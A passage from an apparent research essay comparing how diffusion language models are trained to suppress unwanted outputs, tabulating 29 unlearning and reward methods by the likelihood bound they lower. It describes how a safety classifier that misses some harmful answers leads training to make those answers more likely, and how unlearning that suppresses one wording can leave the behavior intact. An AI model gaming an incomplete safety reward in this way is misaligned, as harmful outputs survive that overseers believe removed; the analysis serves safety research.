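The combined score is a harmonic mean, so one very low value pulls it close to zero. But the privacy test still revealed a real problem, because gradient difference had made the answers far less likely than they would be in a model that had never seen them. An attacker could treat such unusually low probabilities as a sign that someone had tried to remove the answers.

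This privacy test requires a retrained model, but unlearning is supposed to make retraining unnecessary. The compression and retraining tests described earlier require access to the weights, and Dorna and colleagues recommend them for a final audit before deployment, not for routine use.

### A count of published methods

The lists in four of these papers give a rough count of methods. Wang and colleagues compare six ways of training diffusion language models on rewards or preferences, and Tang and colleagues name seven more, including their own. Dorna and colleagues implement nine unlearning methods for ordinary language models. Lee and colleagues convert six unlearning methods to masked diffusion models and add MDU. The lists have 29 entries in total, but gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO each appear in both unlearning lists.

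If any term in a method's training objective pushes down the likelihood of the unwanted output, we classify the method by the kind of likelihood in that term, even if another term raises the likelihood of a substitute. If training only moves the model toward a fixed target or raises the likelihood of other outputs, we classify the method as matching a target. ESPO, for instance, counts as lowering an ELBO because *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the ELBO as a stand-in for the likelihood of a whole answer, good or bad.

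| What training does to the unwanted output | Rewards and preferences, diffusion language models | Unlearning, ordinary language models | Unlearning, diffusion language models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers its ELBO | LLaDA-1.5, UniGRPO, ESPO | – | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 8 |
| Lowers an intended upper bound | SPG | – | – | 1 |
| Matches a target | GDSD, DMPO, EMBR | IdkNLL, UNDIAL, RMU | MDU | 7 |
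| Lowers the exact likelihood of one wording or path | LLaDOU, TraceRL, d2 | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, IdkDPO, AltPO | – | 9 |
| Lowers an estimate that is not a bound | D1, wd1 | – | WGA | 3 |
| Unclear | LFPO | – | – | 1 |

Eight of the 29 entries lower an ELBO, and another nine lower the exact likelihood of something narrower than the behavior. SPG is the only entry designed to lower an upper bound, but with the settings in its experiments, the part it trains on isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

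Some of these entries are judgment calls. D1 and wd1 estimate the likelihood of an answer in one step, by predicting every token while the whole answer is masked. Suppose a model writes AB or BA, each half the time, and never AA. Each position is an A half the time, so the one-step estimate gives all three answers a probability of 0.25. This is too low for AB and too high for AA, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. But Tang and colleagues group wd1 with the methods that use an ELBO, which would raise the count from eight to nine.

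WGA multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability. If training treats that weight as a constant, the method lowers average probability instead of average log probability, so it pushes hardest on tokens that still have high probability. The EUBO has the same advantage over the ELBO, but WGA doesn't provide a bound. LFPO trains on a separate set of bad answers, and the description by Tang and colleagues doesn't show which row it belongs in.

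The three path-based methods are less of a concern than their row suggests. The probability of one path is a lower bound on the probability of the answer, since other paths may lead to the same answer. But these methods sample new paths from the model, so their gradient is correct on average, as it is in ordinary reinforcement learning with freshly sampled answers.

The count is weak evidence of how often people use these methods. Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues wrote their papers to improve on ELBO training, so they had reason to include ELBO methods for comparison. Five of the eight entries in the first row are there because Lee and colleagues were testing whether methods for ordinary models also work on diffusion models. The count also gives a widely used method the same weight as one that has only been tried in the paper that introduced it.

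### The strict error and its wider form

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO change rows when they move from an ordinary model to a diffusion model, though their formulas stay nearly the same. In an ordinary model, they lower the exact probability of one wording. In a diffusion model, they lower the ELBO of that wording, which adds a second gap:

log P(fact) = ELBO of one wording + gap from filling orders + gap from other wordings

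Suppose a diffusion model states a fact 30% of the time and uses the wording in the forget set 1% of the time, while the ELBO of that wording corresponds to a probability of 0.01%. In logarithms,

−1.20 = −9.21 + 4.61 + 3.40

The gap from filling orders is variational error in the strict sense, and it arises only where the likelihood is intractable, as in VAEs, image diffusion models and masked diffusion language models. An ordinary language model would not have the gap of 4.61, but it could still have the one of 3.40. This wider problem affects any method that suppresses one wording, one attack or whatever one classifier detects, on any kind of model. An upper bound on the likelihood of a single sentence would not fix it.

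### Negative signals in released models

The strict error is possible in at least two released models. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe masked diffusion language models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Their reinforcement learning uses the ELBO as a proxy for the exact likelihood and maximizes the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A )

where A is the advantage, ρ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, estimated from the ELBO, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. There is no separate upper bound for bad answers.

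Clipping limits the damage an unsound penalty can do in one round. For a bad answer, the objective stops improving once ρ falls below 1 − ε_low. If ε_low were 0.2, the answer would stop contributing after its ELBO had fallen by about 0.22. But each new round measures ρ relative to the updated model. If an answer kept coming up, twenty rounds could lower its ELBO by about 4.5, which would make the answer look almost 90 times rarer.

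The training did not visibly harm the models. In its higher-quality mode, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 on 33 benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for its predecessor. But Bie and colleagues had also taught it to correct tokens it had already written, so the gain may not come from reinforcement learning. Benchmark averages also don't show whether penalized answers became rare. Correcting tokens gives the model more routes to the same answer, which a likelihood estimate has to account for.

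Ordinary language models get their negative signals in other ways. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, as a model trained with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt and lowers the exact likelihood of those below average. Tang and colleagues describe the training of Kimi K2, also released in 2025, as matching a target in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward. A poor answer therefore gets a lower target instead of being pushed down without limit. In GPT-5's safety training, as OpenAI describes it (see the previous section), seriously unsafe answers get no reward.

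None of these three signals involves the strict error. Training on one wording is also less of a problem than in unlearning, because the model keeps writing new answers. The larger risk is that the reward misses some harmful answers. For example, a model might write six harmful answers to a prompt, of which the safety classifier catches five. If each flagged answer gets a reward of 0 and the missed one gets 1, the advantages are −0.17 and +0.83, so training makes the missed answer more likely, although it is as harmful as the rest. In the experiments with Jev, missed harm rose under a yes-or-no reward like this one, but not under the probability reward.

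These descriptions cover only a few models, and they don't show whether any company has used gradient ascent to unlearn something in a product.

### Whether the gap stays small

Some evidence supports plain ELBO penalties. Ou and colleagues report gains of 20 to 40 points on Countdown over methods that treat each token separately. They apply the ELBO to the whole answer, where it is a bound on the log-likelihood, because a diffusion model has no fixed order in which to assign each token its own probability. The SPG results also support plain penalties, as does the proof that a small gap means a small error in each update.

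The comparison between ESPO and GDSD tests more directly how much avoiding the ELBO helps. Tang and colleagues trained Dream-7B with both methods and averaged the accuracy over three answer lengths. One version of GDSD also centers the scores by subtracting the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary from each token's log-probability. This cancels a constant that nobody can compute.

| Training | Sudoku | Countdown |
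|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| ESPO (lowers the ELBO of bad answers) | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| GDSD without centering | 81.3% | 67.5% |
| GDSD with centering | 91.4% | 83.5% |

On Countdown, replacing the ELBO with a target added only 0.7 points, while centering added 16. But on LLaDA-8B, centering lowered Countdown accuracy from 83.1% to 80.4%. Details unrelated to the direction of a bound can therefore matter more than the bound itself.

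The 9.5-point gain on Sudoku might come from avoiding the ELBO, but Sudoku results depend heavily on when training stops. In one run, the centered version stayed near 50% accuracy for about 4,000 steps and then jumped to about 90%, while the version without centering reached about 80%. Stopping both runs early would have reversed their ranking.

The opposing view is that optimization exploits the gap even if it starts out small. The best evidence is the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training, and the two-token experiment by Jiang and colleagues showed the same tendency for ELBOs. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which errors in the ELBO ratio made reinforcement learning collapse. But a collapse alone doesn't prove that the direction of the bound caused it. Tang and colleagues note that even rounding errors can cause one, by making the probabilities used in training differ slightly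 from those used to generate answers.

Both views fit the evidence if the outcome depends on how training works. In the cases where a problem clearly survived, training could easily lower the bound without removing the behavior, for example by defeating a one-step attack or a single decoder. Plain penalties worked well in reinforcement learning, which has the safeguards described earlier. Gradient ascent on a fixed forget set lacks most of those safeguards, so a falling ELBO there is weaker evidence that the behavior has been suppressed.

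Developers could check during training whether the gap between the exact likelihood and the ELBO is growing. At regular intervals, they could take a few penalized answers of about ten tokens, compute the exact likelihood of each under random filling orders, and compare it with the ELBO. If the gap grew, they could tighten the bound before continuing. They would still need to sample from the model with its normal settings, because this check doesn't cover its actual sampler or other wordings of those answers.
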